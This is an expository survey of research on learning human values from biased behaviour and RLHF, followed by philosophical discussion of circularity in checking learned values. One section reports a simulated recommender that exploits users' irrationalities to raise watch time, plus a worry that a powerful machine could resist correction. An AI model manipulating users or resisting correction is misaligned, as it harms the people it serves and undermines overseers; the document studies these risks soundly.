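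Shah and colleagues tried to avoid the choice by having a neural network learn the planner from behaviour. Because any values could explain the behaviour if the planner were unrestricted, they assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the network was first trained on 7,000 tasks with known rewards. In the other, it was given no rewards and started as a nearly perfect planner, which training then adjusted.

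They tested both on 12 simulated agents moving around small grids. Some were short-sighted, some over- or underconfident, some prone to temptation, and half also made random errors. The score was the share of the available reward a machine would collect by acting on the values it had inferred.

| What the learner assumed about planning | Average share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Perfect planning | 67% |
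| Boltzmann planning | 80% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned, starting from near-perfect planning | 86% |
| Learned, with neither kind of help | 3% |

Learning the bias therefore worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the last row shows how much of the success came from the extra assumptions. The network without those assumptions was the best at predicting behaviour. When the agent was a perfect planner, this network predicted 72% of its moves on new maps but collected only 3% of the reward. An exact planning calculation collected 98% of the reward but predicted only 26% of the moves, partly because several moves are often equally good. Choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have favoured the one that got the values almost entirely wrong.

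Learning the planner also has a practical drawback, because a neural network only approximates planning. For the same agent, the learned planner scored about 87%, compared with 98% for the exact calculation. Although the exact calculation wrongly assumed that agents plan perfectly, it beat the network trained on known rewards for every biased agent that made no random errors. With agents that did make random errors, its score fell as low as 9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data.

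### Irrational choices can reveal more

A person's bias can help a learner that models it correctly. If someone always picks the better of two options, the learner can tell which option is better but not by how much. Someone who chooses by the Boltzmann model picks the worse option more often when the two are close in value, so the learner can infer the difference in value from how often they make that mistake.

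Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same thing for many other departures from perfect rationality. They simulated eight kinds, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. In small random decision problems, a learner with a correct model of the bias could learn more from seven of the eight than from perfect rationality, if the bias had the right strength. The exception was a version of prospect theory.

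One of Chan and colleagues' examples is a car merging into traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges the same way whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares about speed goes off the road to overtake, while one who cares less merges normally. There were four possible sets of preferences, so a guess would give the true one a probability of 25%. The learner typically still gave it 25% after watching the far-sighted driver, but 50% after watching the most short-sighted one. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to behave short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

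The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model. When it treated every agent as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted agent heads for a small reward nearby because it ignores a larger one further off. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. Data can therefore make a good human-derived prior worse. In many cases, though, the learner needed to model only the right kind of bias and could be wrong about its strength.

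All of this comes from simulations because, as Chan and colleagues explain, an experimenter can't score an inference about a real person's values without already knowing those values.

### How accurate the model must be

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human choice, so it matters how quickly errors in the inferred values grow with errors in the model. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result about this.

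The discouraging result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. For any data and any assumed choice model, the true model can be arbitrarily close to the assumed one and still make the squared error in the inferred reward more than half of the largest possible. This holds even if every action in the data is the one the person was most likely to take. The proof uses a hypothetical person who matches the assumed model except at the exact actions in the data. Unlike real drivers, such a person might be very likely to turn the wheel by 10.3 degrees but not by 10.2 or 10.4.

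The encouraging result rules out people like that. It requires choices to respond smoothly to rewards, so that if raising some reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the true and assumed models

The divergence is Kullback–Leibler, as in the RLHF penalty, averaged over the situations the person meets, and c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Halving the divergence halves the upper bound on the squared error, so improving the model is worthwhile.

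However, the guarantee can be very loose. Hong and colleagues derive an upper bound on the divergence that results when the learner misjudges a person's short-sightedness. Suppose there are four actions and rewards of at most 1, and the person multiplies rewards by 0.8 for each step of delay while the learner assumes 0.9. The bound is then 40, whereas a learner that assumed people choose completely at random would have a divergence of at most ln 4, about 1.4. The formula shows that small mistakes have limited effects, but its bounds are too high to establish that the effect is small in a particular case.

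Their experiment with real people is more informative. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and the learner had to infer where the pad was. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate them, then had the learner model the players as a mixture of this network and a near-perfect pilot. The learner's error shrank as the human network's share of the mixture grew, with no sudden failures.

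That is encouraging, but the experimenters improved the model by mixing in the right answer, and psychologists who revise a theory can't be sure that they are moving towards the truth. It is also hard to check whether real people meet the smoothness condition, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it. They warn that a designer who relied on the guarantee where it doesn't apply could get catastrophically bad values without noticing.

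### People who are still learning

Each of these models treats a person's way of choosing as fixed, but people also learn what they like as they make choices. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries a range of film genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. A recommender that assumed the early choices reflected settled tastes would infer preferences the viewer doesn't have.

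What the recommender can learn depends on how the viewer learns. The viewer may be a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the recommender can recover only the best option for such a viewer. Someone who watches only thrillers from the first day has no regret whether they love thrillers and dislike everything else or like all genres equally, so the recommender can't tell which is true. To find the favourite, the recommender can predict that it is the viewer's last choice.

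The other possibility is a viewer who chooses by the Boltzmann model, using estimates of their own tastes that improve with time. Here frequencies reveal the whole ranking. If p(a) is the share of choices that went to option a, the recommender estimates

R(a) = (1/β) × (ln p(a) − the average of ln p over all options)

Suppose a viewer chooses thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. With β = 1, the estimates are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. The viewer's early experiments distort these shares, but those experiments become a smaller fraction of all choices over time. If the viewer learns fast enough, the recommender's average error roughly halves each time the number of choices quadruples.

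Two of the requirements are demanding. The viewer has to try every genre, and the error limit is weakest for genres they rarely choose. The recommender also has to know β. If the true value is 2 and it assumes 1, it will still rank the genres correctly but will estimate every gap between them at twice its true size. The paper proves some of its claims, leaves others as conjectures, and reports no experiments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also concede that the Boltzmann model isn't a realistic account of people's limited rationality. Their viewer is still learning but has none of the systematic biases that Evans and colleagues modelled.

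### Giving biased answers less weight

Agents on small maps are a long way from chatbots. Horter and colleagues apply the idea to RLHF by giving each comparison its own value of the rationality parameter β:

β = logistic(k(θ − D)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

D is a language model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. The threshold θ is the point at which β falls to one half, and k sets how abruptly it falls. On their larger dataset they used k = 30 and θ = 0.40, which gives:

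| Estimated probability of bias (D) | β |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.998 |
| 0.35 | 0.82 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 0.60 | 0.002 |

A comparison with β near 0 has almost no effect on the reward model, so the method learns mainly from the choices it doesn't find suspicious. It never reverses a rater's choice. Suppose three raters out of four fall for the Linda problem, and the language model assigns D = 0.5 to their choices and D = 0.3 to the fourth rater's. With β fixed at 1, the three outvote the fourth. With the formula, each of the three gets a β of about 0.05 and the fourth gets 0.95, so at the start of training the fourth has almost seven times as much influence as the other three together.

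D has to describe the answer the rater chose, not just the question. When Horter and colleagues lowered β for every question that invited a bias, the results were no better than with a fixed β. Lowering β for the whole question also gives less weight to raters who avoided the bias, whose answers are the most useful.

Horter and colleagues simulated careless raters in their experiments instead of using human ones. They took multiple-choice questions that other researchers had designed to provoke cognitive biases, and kept one correct answer and one biased answer for each. They labelled the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one, trained a reward model on these labels, and used it to tune Mistral 7B, a small open language model.

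On the larger dataset, which has 2,900 test questions covering 29 biases, the tuned model chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time. Before tuning it had managed 42.4%, and with β fixed at 1 it managed 1.8%. Other fixed values and random ones did about as badly. The outcome also depended on how many of the labels were biased:

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers with β = 1 | Correct answers with adjusted β |
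|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The middle column clearly shows how RLHF can amplify errors in its labels. Labels that were wrong 75% of the time led to a model that was wrong 98% of the time, and the adjusted β prevented most of the damage.

The improvement over the untuned model is harder to interpret. Random guessing between two options would score 50%, so the untuned model did worse than chance and the tuned one did moderately better. Tuning also rewarded the model for answering in the required format, which may account for part of the gain. A second model, Qwen3-8B, went from 45.8% to 60.0%.

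The second dataset is too small to add much evidence. It has 205 questions about eight biases, and only 21 of the questions were for testing. The method scored 49.2%, compared with 9–10% with fixed β, but its lead of 8.3 percentage points over the untuned model was not statistically significant.

### The judge and the answer key

The method can only remove a bias that the judging language model can detect. On the larger dataset, the judge identified the more biased of two answers 82% of the time, but its accuracy varied greatly between biases. For the 21 biases it judged with more than 85% accuracy, the adjusted β raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with fixed β. For the four it judged with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most one point. Across all biases, the rank correlation between the judge's accuracy and the improvement was 0.84.

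Horter and colleagues argue that the method works even with a fairly poor judge. They added random noise to the judge's scores and found that the adjustments still helped more than they harmed when the judge was right only 57% of the time. However, they calculated this from the β values alone, without training new models on the noisier scores. Random noise is also the easiest kind of error to handle. A judge that consistently mistook a sound preference for a bias would remove that preference from the data every time.

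Every test question had a known answer, which makes these results much less applicable to ordinary RLHF than they look. Horter and colleagues needed the answers to mark the tests, and they also used known answers to choose k and θ for the larger dataset. They used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases that the judge consistently scored backwards, and flipped its scores for those. On the smaller dataset they set θ at the median bias score, which doesn't require known answers. That probably worked because each question paired one biased answer with one correct one, so the median fell between the two groups.

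Comparisons of real chatbot answers don't come in such pairs and have no answer key to show whether raters are right to prefer, say, lists. A developer would have to decide how much of what raters like is a mistake before setting θ. The judge can't provide an independent check, since it also learned from human data.

### Overruling the rater

Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences that biases hide, so their method is a form of preference purification. They acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret people's explicit choices risks paternalism, but say they allow it only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts save busy people time, but that a language model doesn't need them and shouldn't pass them on to its users.

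This is a good answer when the rater has broken a rule of probability, because the rater would probably accept the correction. It is weaker when psychologists have documented a pattern but don't agree that it is a mistake, such as the high prices owners ask for their mugs. If the judge treated that pattern as a bias, it would discount the choices even of owners who really would be sorry to lose their mugs. The formula cannot distinguish the two cases, because D is a single number for both.

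Raters also have no chance to object, because they aren't told when their choice gets a β near zero and so counts for almost nothing. An estate agent who suspects that a client is making a mistake can ask, and the client can explain that the garden is worth the long commute. A developer could similarly send suspicious comparisons back to the raters with the judge's reason attached. That would cost more than adjusting β, but it would let raters decide for themselves whether they had made an error.

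Horter and colleagues excluded one category, questions about stereotypes, because these concern social rather than cognitive bias. A reward model trained with their method could therefore answer the Linda problem correctly and still learn its raters' prejudices.

### A machine that knows people's weaknesses

Even an accurate model of human error may be dangerous. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that a machine can use such a model to exploit people. A machine with goals of its own that knows only what people want has to offer them something they value in return for their cooperation, but if it knows only their irrationalities, it can get their cooperation without giving them anything. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that machines should learn values directly, rather than learning biases first and then deducing values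 from behaviour, the approach Evans and colleagues took.

They illustrate this with a simulated video recommender, whose only goal is that the user watches a video to the end. Each day it picks one of 1,000 videos. Five features of a video relate to the user's preferences, such as its genre, and five to the user's irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The probability that the user finishes a video is

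exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video's tricks and the ones that work on this user. Only preferences count towards the benefit to the user, which is 10 − 100Δ_R². Doing something else instead is worth 0.

For example, one video might have Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.80, and another might have Δ_R² = 0.15 and Δ_p² = 0.10. The user would finish the first video 43% of the time and gain 5 from it. The recommender instead picks the second video, which the user would finish 78% of the time but which would leave them worse off by 5.

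In a simulation of 150 users, a recommender designed to maximize finished videos and given full information about the users got them to finish about 77% of its videos on average, but their average reward was about −2.4. A recommender that always chose the video the user would like best got them to finish only about 46%, but their average reward was about +3. Among the recommenders designed to maximize finished videos, the one that started with information only about users' preferences did the least harm, and the one with information only about their irrationalities did more harm at first than later.

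These results support the warning better than the advice. The recommender that left users at +3 and the one that left them at −2.4 both had perfect information about users' preferences, so the difference came from their goals. Withholding users' irrationalities from the recommender didn't help for long either. The recommender that began with preferences alone inferred the irrationalities from what people watched, and its users' reward also fell towards −2.4. Much of the outcome also follows from Gorman and Armstrong's model, in which preferences and irrationalities have exactly the same effect on viewing and satisfying an irrationality never benefits the user, although some real viewers enjoy a cliffhanger.

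The advice is also hard to follow. Armstrong's own theorem with Mindermann means that a machine needs normative assumptions, and Gorman and Armstrong accept that designers would have to supply these gradually, by trial and error. They worry that a machine could become powerful before this work is finished and then resist further correction. Language models have already learned much about human biases from text. The judge in the larger experiment by Horter and colleagues was a small model that anyone can download, and a company could use the same scores to find the answers that best exploit a bias.

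## The circularity objection

The language model that Horter and colleagues used to spot biased ratings had itself learned from human writing. If most people mistake some bias for good sense, the model probably does too, and it will let ratings with that bias through. A similar worry applies to any machine that takes its first assumptions from human judgement and whose makers then ask people whether it has learned the right values. Set out as an argument, the worry has four premises:

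1. The prior comes from human judgement.
2. Designers accept the values a machine has learned because people approve of them.
3. That approval comes from the same faculties as the prior.
4. Agreement between a faculty and itself is no evidence that the faculty is right.

People's approval therefore gives no reason to think the learned values are correct, although they may be.

People have disputed every step of the argument. Sarma and Hay could deny premise 1 because their prior comes from emotions that humans share with other mammals, though someone still has to judge whether rage belongs in it. A designer who denies premise 2 needs some reason besides approval for accepting the values. Those who deny premise 3 say that people have several faculties, which can be used to correct one another. One reply to premise 4 is that any source of belief must eventually be defended by relying on that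 same source. Another is that a check is informative if it could have failed. Finally, some people grant all four premises but think the resulting demand is impossible to meet, since no non-human standard of human values exists.

### Three circular tests

The usual test of a value learner compares it with human preferences that its developers held back from training. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, turn this kind of comparison into a "driver's test" for robots. A robot with policy π passes if, in every situation s,

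V*(s) − V(π, s) ≤ ε

where V*(s) is the most reward that any policy could collect from there, V(π, s) is what the robot's policy would collect, and ε is the shortfall the tester will tolerate. Such tests can be very short. Under some assumptions, a tester who designs the environments has to watch the robot in only two of them to check it for infinitely many. But both V*(s) and V(π, s) use the tester's own reward function, which Brown and colleagues treat as the ground truth. If the tester is the manager who takes 5 points off applicants with foreign names, a robot that copies the deduction passes. A robot that ignores names fails as soon as those 5 points decide who gets a job.

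Evans and colleagues instead asked people to explain the same routes that their learner had explained. This is weaker evidence than held-out preferences, because the manager knows which applicants she prefers, whereas these people were guessing about someone else with no more information than the learner had. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that countless other explanations also fit the routes, so where the people and the learner agreed, they had made similar assumptions.

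A language model used to detect bias learned what counts as a bias from people, so it is less independent of human judgment than it may seem. But human writing contains corrections as well as mistakes. Most people get the Linda problem wrong, but the books that discuss it explain the right answer, so a model trained on them can do better than the average rater. Such corrections don't exist for a bias that nobody has noticed or written about.

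### What shared errors do to a check

How much a check is worth depends on whether the checker makes the same mistakes as the prior. Suppose a prior gives a yes-or-no verdict on 1,000 cases and is wrong about 100 of them. A person then checks every verdict, and this person is also wrong about 100 of the 1,000 cases. The two sets of errors may be unrelated, may partly coincide or may be identical:

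| Overlap between the errors | Prior's errors caught | Errors let through | Correct verdicts rejected | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only by chance | 90 | 10 | 90 | 82% |
| Half shared | 45 | 55 | 45 | 91% |
| All shared | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

In the middle row, the checker shares 50 of the prior's errors and misses another 5 by chance. The checker is right 90% of the time in all three rows, but it agrees with the machine more often as it catches fewer errors. A developer who chose the checker that agreed with the machine most often would therefore pick the one that catches no errors.

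Bayes' rule turns this into a measure of how much an approval is worth. Before the check, the odds that a given verdict is correct are 900 to 100, or 9 to 1. An approval multiplies them by

P(approve | verdict correct) / P(approve | verdict wrong)

When the errors overlap only by chance, this ratio is 0.90/0.10 = 9, and the odds rise to 81 to 1. When half are shared, it is 0.95/0.55, about 1.7, and the odds rise only to about 15.5 to 1. When all are shared, it is 1 and the odds don't change. The objection's conclusion that approval adds no support is therefore strictly true only when all the errors are shared. When half are shared, approval adds some support, though much less than the 91% agreement suggests.

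More checkers help only with errors that aren't shared. This example assumes that the checkers' unshared errors are independent. If they share no errors, a second checker cuts the number that get through from 10 to 1. If everyone shares the same 50 errors, a second checker cuts the number from 55 to about 50, and a thousand more checkers would still leave those 50.

### The problem of the criterion

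To count the shared errors, someone has to know which verdicts are errors. Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, traces this difficulty to an ancient puzzle that Montaigne restated. People need a procedure to tell true appearances from false ones, but to check that the procedure picks out the true ones, they must already know which ones are true. Chisholm compares this with sorting apples. Anyone can separate good apples from bad by knowing how a good apple looks and tastes, but people who set out to sort their beliefs don't yet have such a test.

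Chisholm separates two questions: what people know, and how they can decide whether they know something. Sceptics say that people can't answer either question without first answering the other, so they can't answer either. "Methodists" start with a general rule and use it to decide which cases count as knowledge. "Particularists" start with cases they are sure of and work out rules that fit them.

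Designers of value learners make the same choice between methodism and particularism. The doctor who resets an unconscious patient's parameters to the values that expected utility theory requires is a methodist. Armstrong is closer to particularism when he suggests labelling a few clear biases and letting the machine work out the rest.

Chisholm objects that methodists adopt a sweeping rule without any reason to prefer it to others. A rule can also reject good beliefs along with bad ones. For example, David Hume's rule that knowledge must come from sensations left him unable to say whether physical objects exist.

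Chisholm prefers particularism. He would trust the senses, for example, unless he had a reason to doubt them on a particular occasion, such as having taken a drug. But he admits that methodists and sceptics would reject this starting point, and concludes that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question."

His approach is more convincing for perception than for values. When he looks at his hand, it is hard to imagine what could show that it isn't there. Moral judgements can feel just as certain and later lose nearly all their support, so a particularist about values may start from mistaken judgements.

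### Does every source of belief face the same circle?

If human judgement can be checked only by using human judgement, it shares this problem with other sources of belief, including the senses. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that the senses are reliable. If someone sees a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, a friend can look too or a camera can record the scene, but someone has to look at the photograph. Even a science good enough to predict where goldfinches will be would rest on earlier observations. If people checked many such beliefs and found 97% of them true, they would still have used the senses to establish that the senses are reliable.

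Alston calls this *epistemic circularity*. In ordinary circular reasoning, the conclusion appears among the premises. Here the premises only report what people believed and what was there, but in accepting those reports the arguer relies in practice on the conclusion that the senses are reliable. Alston thinks memory, introspection and reasoning are probably in the same position. Moral judgement seems to be as well, since it is hard to argue that people judge well about what matters without using some judgement about what matters.

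He argues that the circularity is less of a problem than it seems. Suppose a person is justified in believing what they see as long as they have no good reason to doubt it. They can then be justified in believing each report about the goldfinch without first proving that their eyes are reliable, and they can use many such reports to support the conclusion that the senses are reliable. Requiring a proof of reliability first leads to a regress, because that proof would need its own proof.

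This replies directly to premise 4, but Alston himself sets out its limits. A circular argument can't rationally persuade anyone who really doubts the source, because that person will doubt the reports too. And no one can justify all their beliefs at once without taking something on trust.

The reply also works for sources that deserve no trust. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston himself pointed out in 1993 that if gazing into a crystal ball is reliable, a gazer can use its track record to show that it is. So human judgement and eyesight can face the same circle without being equally trustworthy, but a critic has to offer a more specific objection than the circle. In *Circularity*, the philosopher of science John Norton similarly argues that a critic must show that a particular circle does harm. He thinks the circles in mature sciences do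 none.

Psychologists have already found specific reasons to doubt human judgement. The encyclopedia article describes a common view that a reason to think a source unreliable undermines every belief that rests on it, and that a circular argument can't restore those beliefs. A manager who learns that she marks down applicants with foreign names can't show that she was fair by rereading the applications and finding that she still agrees with her scores. She can still give her judgement of spelling mistakes the benefit of the doubt, because nobody has questioned it. Alston's defence therefore protects human judgement in general, but not where someone has documented a bias.

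### Checks that could have failed

Some circular checks are worthless even when nobody has raised a doubt. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagines Roxanne, who has no evidence that her car's fuel gauge is reliable, although it is. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right this time. She does this many times and infers that the gauge is always right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses her case to show that such reasoning has a problem beyond failing to convince doubters, since nobody in the story doubts the gauge.

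Roxanne would have reached the same conclusion with a broken gauge. Every reading passes her check, right or wrong, so the check's likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1. If she had once driven until the car stopped and then checked the gauge, it could have failed the test, so passing would have been evidence that it worked.

By this standard, people can sometimes check their own judgement usefully. Savage redescribed the Allais gambles as lottery tickets and found that he no longer agreed with one of his answers. He relied only on his own judgement, but the new description made it possible for him to reject his first answer. Cheung and colleagues tested chatbots in a similar way by swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no", which could reveal inconsistent answers.

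A check for an error must be able to fail when that error is present. People often reject a chatbot's answers for being rude or off the point, but their approval can't test for padding if they all take length as a sign of care. Their rejections of rude answers may even make the process look more rigorous than it is.

### Reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers have a method for correcting judgements using other judgements. Nelson Goodman described it for rules of reasoning. People accept a rule if it fits the inferences they are willing to make, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. John Rawls applied the idea to justice under the name *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgements until they agree. For example, a manager may think that jobs should go to the best candidate and also that her nephew,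 who isn't the best candidate, should get a job. She can change her mind about her nephew, or she can limit the principle to people she isn't related to.

Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, explains that Rawls started only from *considered judgements*, which people make when they are well informed, are neither frightened nor upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. The manager's view of her nephew probably fails the last condition. Many RLHF ratings would also make poor starting points, because raters have to choose even when they have no opinion.

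Rawls also allowed people to discard judgements in which they have little confidence. Knight argues that this would backfire for someone with far-right commitments who feels some attraction to equality and liberty but isn't sure about either. It would remove the judgements most likely to improve this person's views. A value learner that treats hesitant ratings as noise could make the same mistake.

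The best-known criticism is that the method only makes prejudices consistent. Richard Brandt objected that beliefs can be perfectly coherent and still be fiction, so a person needs some independent reason to trust the judgements she starts with. The manager who limits her principle to strangers has made her views consistent, but she still gives her nephew the job. Armstrong says his own research agenda has the same weakness.

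Singer (2005), in *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*, uses psychology to criticise the practice of testing moral theories against intuitions. People often object that utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, conflicts with common moral intuitions. For example, it could justify killing one person to give enough other people a small benefit. Singer replies that many moral judgements come from mental shortcuts, which weakens them as objections to a theory and makes reflective equilibrium a poor way to test one. As *Fresh Air?* explains, he rejects the assumption that intuitions are data for testing moral principles, and supports this with Joshua Greene's research on how people make moral judgements.

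Singer is right that a judgement's origin can be a reason to distrust it. But psychology alone doesn't show which mental shortcuts lead to wrong judgements, and a shortcut that makes people reluctant to kill may be a good one. Singer also has to start from some judgement. If he starts from the principle that everyone's interests count equally, that principle came from human minds too, even if it seems more like reasoning than feeling.

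Rawls's own version of the method answers part of the criticism. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, a person also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and theories about matters such as psychology and economics. To stop the same judgements from counting twice, Norman Daniels added the condition that these background theories must have some support apart from the judgements behind the principles. Knight gives the example of someone who is convinced that nobody should be very badly off and supports this conviction with two theories: that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices, and that nobody is really responsible for their choices. If the person's only reason for believing the second theory is the original conviction, the two theories give that conviction no further support.

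Daniels's condition deals with the same problem as the table of shared errors. A theory built from a judgement will share that judgement's mistakes, so it will support the judgement whether or not the judgement is sound. Michael DePaul considers the condition unnecessary, partly because people could catch faulty principles by considering enough cases. That should work when the faults vary from case to case. If the same prejudice affects every case, considering more cases won't expose it, just as hiring more raters from the same source won't expose the errors they share.

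### When human faculties disagree

A straw in a glass of water looks bent but feels straight. Touch can correct sight here because water bends light but doesn't distort touch. People who deny premise 3 hope values can be corrected in a similar way, with reasoning correcting feeling, considered approval correcting impulsive choice, and people from one culture noticing what people from another missed.

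This is the most useful of the replies, although the number of faculties matters less than whether they go wrong for the same reasons. A manager brought up to distrust foreigners may feel uneasy about an applicant and then, on reflection, find arguments for rejecting him. The feeling and the arguments come from the same upbringing, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. A rater from the applicant's own country would probably have other prejudices but not that one, which makes her a better check on it than a second manager from the same town as the first.

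When faculties disagree, as with the woman who takes cake but approves of salad, someone still has to decide which is right. People can check whether the straw that looks bent really is by taking it out of the water, but to settle a disagreement about values they usually have to rely on another judgement, which brings back the circularity Chisholm described.

### Is there anything else to appeal to?

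On the last reply, the premises are true, but nothing better than human approval exists, because the values in question are human. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what makes something a human value. Suppose people's values are whatever they would approve of if they knew all the facts and had thought everything through. That approval would then determine their values rather than be evidence of them, so it would make no sense to check it against a non-human standard. If instead some things are good or bad regardless of what people think, everyone could be wrong, even after long reflection.

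On either view, a rater's approval today can be mistaken. Raters don't know all the facts and haven't thought everything through, so their approval is at best evidence of what they would think if they had. The reply is therefore a defence of ideal human approval, but developers have to work with what raters actually approve of. It also leaves out the parts of a judgement that don't depend on anyone's approval, such as whether a diploma is genuine or two answers contradict each other.

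The circularity is harmless when the person giving approval has authority over the answer. If a machine predicts that a traveller would pay $20 to save an hour, and the traveller understands the question and agrees, little remains to check. Circularity also does little harm when people make different mistakes, because others will notice most of the errors that one person misses. It hides errors when the prior and the people checking it share a source of error, such as the same upbringing, the same instructions to raters, or the same misleading demonstration of what a car can do.

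Developers can find out which situation they are in by planting known mistakes, but not by measuring agreement, since shared errors increase it. Suppose a developer mixes 50 cases that the prior gets wrong with others and counts how many of the wrong verdicts a checker approves. With the checkers in the table, the expected number is 5 if their errors are unrelated to the prior's, about 28 if they share half of them, and 50 if they share them all. To choose the 50 cases, however, the developer must already know that the prior is wrong about them, and must have learned this without asking the same checkers.

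## Criteria for checking a prior independently

To plant known mistakes among a checker's cases, a developer needs a way to recognise mistakes without asking the same people again. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have proposed several standards that might help: truth, consistency, stability, replication, approval after reflection, the origin of a judgement, and moral principle. Three questions help in comparing them:

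1. Does the criterion rest on the same data or judgements as the prior?
2. Can it tell good priors from bad ones?
3. Why should it overrule what people prefer?

All three criteria matter. For example, a standard that ranks outcomes alphabetically doesn't depend on anyone's moral judgement and ranks every pair of options, but nobody has a reason to live by it.

### One child or many

A single preference can serve as a test case for all seven criteria. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports an experiment in which people at a university in Pennsylvania earned $5 for filling in a survey and then received a letter inviting them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some letters had a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced hunger. Others gave statistics about food shortages affecting millions of people in four African countries. People who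 read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and those who read the statistics gave $1.17.

The *identifiable victim effect* is the tendency to give more to help one identified person than to help a large group. A machine that took such donations as a measure of value would start with the prior that people care more than twice as much about feeding one child as about feeding millions. Later researchers have failed to find the effect, so people may not have this preference. It is still a good test case, because even people who accept the finding disagree about whether it reveals a mistake.

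### Truth

Arithmetic gives the correct answer to the Linda problem, and a price list shows which energy tariff is cheapest. Neither depends on the choices that went into the prior, so truth works well as an independent criterion.

*On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2020) sets out the economist Douglas Bernheim's precise version of this criterion for choices. A choice is a mistake only if the person pictured the options in a way that conflicts with the information available to them, and would have chosen something else if they had pictured the options correctly. If Joe overlooks a sign in front of him that lists the fruit, he meets the first condition. But if he would have taken the cake anyway, his choice wasn't a mistake.

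Facts can justify overruling a choice because people usually choose things as a means to something else. Loewenstein and Small describe how Americans gave more blood after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although demand had not risen, and a large surplus went to waste. Telling donors this would correct their view of how to help without questioning their wish to help. Thoma points out that correcting people's choice of means is still a kind of paternalism. If we let people be wrong about what is ultimately good for them, we need a reason not to let them be wrong about how to get it. A machine can avoid most of this problem by giving people the facts and letting them choose again.

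This criterion covers little. Small and colleagues consider the possibility that some donors think a dollar can feed Rokia but would make almost no difference in a famine. If the dollar buys the same food either way, those donors are wrong, and the facts might change their minds. But a donor who knows this and still prefers to help Rokia has made no factual error.

### Consistency

Preferences are *transitive* if someone who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. The best-known argument for transitivity is the *money pump*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates with a stamp collector. She prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and she will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. She walks into a shop with A:

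| Swap | Stamp she now owns | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | C | 10 cents |
| C for B | B | 20 cents |
| B for A | A | 30 cents |

She has the stamp she started with and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades. This gives her some reason to make her preferences consistent, because she is worse off by her own standard as well as the dealer's.

The argument assumes that the collector can weigh stamps against money, and that she will keep paying however much she has lost. A collector who notices the pattern can stop. Some circular preferences also look harmless. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, three boxes of Christmas ornaments each contain a red, a green and a blue ball. A shopper prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison, she finds the two boxes equally attractive in the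 other two colours. It is hard to say which of her three judgements is wrong.

A bigger problem with checking priors for consistency is that a consistent prejudice passes. A manager who takes 5 points off every applicant with a foreign name can still rank all her applicants without a cycle, which would mean preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Every reward function passes too, because it assigns a number to each outcome, and if r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C), then r(A) > r(C). Fitting a reward function to inconsistent judgements therefore hides the inconsistency. If the manager prefers Ann to Bob, Bob to Cy and Cy to Ann equally often, the Boltzmann model gives all three the same score. A designer has to look for cycles in the original judgements before fitting a reward function.

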